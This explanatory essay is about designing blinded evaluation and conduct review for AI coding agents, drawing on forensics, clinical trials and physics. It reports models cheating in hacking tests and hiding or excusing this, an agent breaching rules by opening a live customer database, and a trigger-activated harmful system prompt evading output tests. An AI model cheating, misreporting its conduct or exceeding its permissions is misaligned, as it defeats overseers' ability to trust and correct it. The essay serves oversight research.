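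AISI found that models often did not mention their cheating in their reasoning. Sometimes a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway. When AISI asked about their conduct afterwards, the models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Ghosh's agents, by contrast, disclosed every cheat when asked, perhaps because AISI's hacking exercises had limits that a model could more easily misunderstand. Someone reviewing an agent's conduct should therefore read its action log as well as its own account.

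### A changed system with unchanged answers

An evaluator that sees only outputs may also fail to notice changes to the system that produced them. Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger Judges Do Not See More*, tested this on systems with six parts, including a model, a system prompt, tools and a program that edits the output. For each part, they calculated a *hash*, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the part changes. They then altered one part at a time. Three evaluators graded the outputs, while a separate identity check compared the hashes with the expected ones.

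| Evaluator | Accepted from unaltered systems | Accepted from altered systems | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 97.6% | 88.6% | 9.0 points |
| Qwen3 8B | 99.9% | 89.3% | 10.6 points |
| GPT-5 nano | 99.7% | 94.1% | 5.6 points |
| Identity check | 100% | 0% | 100 points |

The last column shows no steady trend to support Su and colleagues' conclusion that stronger evaluators miss more tampering. Both LLM judges accepted more outputs from unaltered systems than the fixed rules did, and Qwen separated altered from unaltered systems slightly better than the rules did. Accepting an altered system's output was often right, because many alterations left the answer correct.

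The identity check caught every alteration in the main study because each one changed a part on the check's list. When Su and colleagues altered unlisted parts, the check passed the systems even though their outputs changed. It also failed systems after a harmless rewording of the prompt. When the check detects a change, a person must decide whether it matters.

The identity check's main advantage is that it can catch an alteration that ordinary tests never trigger. In one experiment, Su and colleagues altered a system prompt so that it caused harm only when a particular trigger appeared in the input. On ordinary tests, the system made the same decisions as before, so output tests without the trigger could not have caught the change. On 58 inputs with the trigger, 81% of its outputs were harmful. The identity check caught the change.

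Suppose an altered system behaves differently on a fraction ε of the inputs from which tests are drawn. The chance that N random tests include at least one of those inputs is at most N × ε. If the fraction is 1 in 1,000, 100 tests have at most a 10% chance of revealing the change. If it is zero, no number of tests will reveal the change. The experiments used small models and mostly artificial tasks, but this limit applies to any evaluator that sees only outputs.

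In the order-download example, the orchestrator can hash the code and software libraries that the evaluator tested, then block the launch if the hashes have changed. This does not require telling the evaluator anything, so it does not weaken the blinding.

### Recording a judgement before seeing the context

A breach of the agent's instructions is harder to catch without weakening the blinding, because someone has to read the production history, which includes the generator's reasoning, and that reasoning can sway a judge. Forensic scientists face a similar problem. A fingerprint examiner has to compare a smudged print from a crime scene with a suspect's print, but seeing the suspect's print first may lead the examiner to find matching details in the smudge. *Biased and Biasing* describes how the FBI put more emphasis on a fixed order of examination after such circular reasoning helped lead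 it to falsely link Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer, to the 2004 Madrid train bombings.

Dror, Thompson and Meissner (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, proposed a procedure called *linear sequential unmasking*. For a fingerprint, it works like this:

1. The examiner studies the crime-scene print alone and records its features, along with their confidence in the analysis.
2. The examiner then sees the suspect's print.
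3. The examiner may revise the original analysis within set limits, and logs every change.

An earlier version of the procedure allowed unlimited changes as long as examiners documented them. Dror and colleagues wanted limits because documenting a change makes possible bias easier to see but doesn't prevent it. They suggested capping the number of changes, or allowing additions but not deletions. The limits could also depend on the examiner's original confidence. An examiner could revise a tentative judgement fairly freely, but changing a confident one might require a blind review by a colleague or be forbidden.

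*Science, evidence, law, and justice* describes Thompson's reply, based on a mathematical model, to the argument that context makes forensic decisions more accurate. If irrelevant context leads examiners to accept weaker similarities as a match, the risk of convicting an innocent person can rise markedly. The model does not show how often this happens in practice. It also concerns irrelevant context, whereas a log of forbidden commands is directly relevant to whether an agent followed its instructions.

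Changing the order of information may not be enough to prevent bias. In *Challenges and future directions in studying sequencing as a debiasing strategy*, Oberlader and Verschuere (2025) discuss their preregistered experiment in which 308 laypeople judged a fictitious offender's risk of reoffending. Some participants saw only relevant information. Others also saw irrelevant details, either before or after they used a standard tool to calculate a risk score. The irrelevant details biased the final judgements, and seeing them later did not reduce the bias.

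Critics objected that the full forensic method removes irrelevant information instead of delaying it, and that the researchers told participants the correct risk score after they had used the tool, which would not happen to a real expert. The second point makes the result more worrying for a grading pipeline, because the participants moved away from a score they knew to be correct. If an evaluator gives a blind grade, reads the history and then gives a new overall grade, the blind grade may do little to protect the new one from the history's influence, so the pipeline should use the blind grade as its measure of quality.

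### Early access in clinical trials

Clinical trials let some people learn treatment assignments early for specific reasons. For example, a doctor may need to know what a patient has taken in order to treat a serious reaction. Hróbjartsson and colleagues advise trialists to state in advance when this *emergency unblinding* is allowed, and to reveal only that patient's treatment. With minor, reversible reactions, a doctor can sometimes stop the treatment and cautiously restart it without learning what it was. In two samples of protocols from 2016, 81% and 90% addressed the conditions for unblinding.

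Trial protocols differ on whether a serious adverse event should lead to unblinding. *Efficacy and safety of Shengxian Yixin Granule for treating heart failure* requires emergency unblinding after such an event. *StratosPHere 2*, the protocol for a trial in a lung-artery disease, states that such an event should not routinely lead to unblinding. Only designated consultants can reveal a treatment in that trial, and they must document it promptly.

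A protocol for a trial in a nerve disease, *Intravenous immunoglobulin and intravenous methylprednisolone as optimal induction treatment*, comes closest to the forensic procedure. If a doctor needs to know a patient's treatment to change it, staff first complete all secondary outcome measurements. A pharmacist then reveals the treatment, while the coordinating investigator remains blinded.

Blinded staff cannot easily tell whether one arm is suffering more harm than the other. Trials therefore often have a *data monitoring committee*, a small independent group that can review unblinded results during the trial and recommend stopping it. In the heart-failure trial, this committee also reviews a record of every unblinding, grouped by treatment arm. A very high rate, or a marked difference between the arms, triggers a formal check of the blinding.

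A developer should keep a similar record of who opens production histories and whose work those histories cover. If reviewers mostly open the histories of one model's work, they will find more misconduct by that model even if other models behave just as badly.

### Staged unblinding in particle physics

Moreno, Bright-Thonney and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics*, used staged disclosure on the generator's side. Their agents analysed archived data from particle colliders. Physicists often keep the most important data hidden until they have settled on a method, so that they cannot adjust the method to get the answer they expect. The agents followed a similar procedure:

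1. They developed and tested the analysis on simulated data.
2. They ran it on a random 10% of the real data from the hidden region, to look for technical problems. Reviewer agents checked the work, and the system then stopped.
3. A person read a summary and a seven-item checklist, and could approve the analysis, request changes or halt it.
4. The agents analysed the full data only after approval.

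Moreno and colleagues showed one reviewer agent only the original physics request and the work under review. They withheld the methodology and earlier reviews so that the agent would judge the work as an outside referee would.

One analysis shows why it is useful to record changes made after unblinding. The agents measured the strength of a Higgs boson signal, where 1 is the value standard theory predicts. Their first unblinded result was 0.34 ± 1.20. They then found that they had used an arbitrary uncertainty for one source of background, although they had already measured that background directly. Using that measurement instead changed the result to 1.20 ± 1.13.

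The correction was reasonable, and the two results are compatible given their large uncertainties. But the agent made the correction after seeing a result well below the expected value, and might not have looked for the problem if the first result had been close to 1. Because Moreno and colleagues report both results and the reason for the change, readers can judge this.

The barrier in this study was weak because it relied on an instruction not to access the hidden data before approval. Moreno and colleagues acknowledge that the agents can ignore instructions buried in a long context. They leave comparisons between versions of their framework to future work, so the study shows that agents can complete a staged analysis but not that the stages make the results more accurate.

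### The order download in two stages

A developer could apply the same idea to the order download by separating the grade for quality from the review of conduct.

| Step | Who does it | What they can see | What they record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade the quality | Blinded evaluator | Specification, code and hidden tests | A score, and its confidence on each requirement |
| Lock the grade | Orchestrator | The grade and the code | The grade, with a hash of the code |
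| Review the conduct | A separate reviewer | Conduct rules, code and production history, but not the grade | Each breach, with the log entry that shows it |
| Decide | Developer | Both reports | Accept, reject or investigate, with a reason |
| Check before launch | Orchestrator | Hashes of the graded code and the launch version | Whether they match |

Suppose the evaluator gives the code eight out of ten, with high confidence that there is one row per order and less confidence that refunds are clearly marked. The orchestrator locks this grade before starting the conduct reviewer in a new session.

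The conduct reviewer reads the command log first, then the coding agent's reasoning and final report. This order follows the advice in *Biased and Biasing* to start with more objective evidence, for example by watching camera footage before reading eyewitness testimony. The reviewer sees in the log that the agent opened the live customer database, and records the command and the rule it broke. The reviewer hasn't seen the code's score, so a good score can't lead it to excuse the breach.

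The developer rejects the work because of the breach, but the quality grade stays at eight. Combining the two findings into a single score of, say, five would make good code from a disobedient agent look the same as mediocre code from an obedient one.

The history may also contain evidence about quality. Suppose the coding agent wrote in its reasoning that refunds made near midnight might show the wrong date, but never tested this. The conduct reviewer should not change the grade. Instead, the developer can write a new test with a refund just before midnight and give it to a fresh blinded evaluator without saying where the idea came from. The evaluator can then use the clue without reading the coding agent's account of its own work. If the code fails, the developer records the new grade alongside the old one, with the reason for the change.

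Reviewing every history may be impractical. A developer could review a random sample, plus any work that meets conditions set in advance, such as a sudden jump in the hidden-test score. The random sample matters because those conditions may miss some kinds of misconduct.

### Parts of the design that need testing

Neither Su's team nor Oberlader and Verschuere had an AI evaluator lock a blind grade before a separate reviewer examined the history.

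The conduct reviewer is the part most likely to fail, because persuasive reasoning could mislead it as it misled the judges that Tu and colleagues tested. Reading the log first might help, but the forensic experiment gives little reason to expect it. It is also unclear whether developers should restrict a judge from changing grades it gave confidently. Dror and colleagues proposed that rule for human examiners but offered no experimental results for it, and it would help only if an LLM judge's stated confidence reliably indicates whether its grade is correct.

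A developer could test the full design on 100 finished artifacts of known quality, after planting a breach in half of the logs. One evaluator would read everything and report on quality and conduct, while the two-stage version would assess the same work separately. The developer would then compare the accuracy of the quality grades, the share of breaches caught and the number of false accusations. If the single evaluator did as well on all three, the second stage would not be worth adding.
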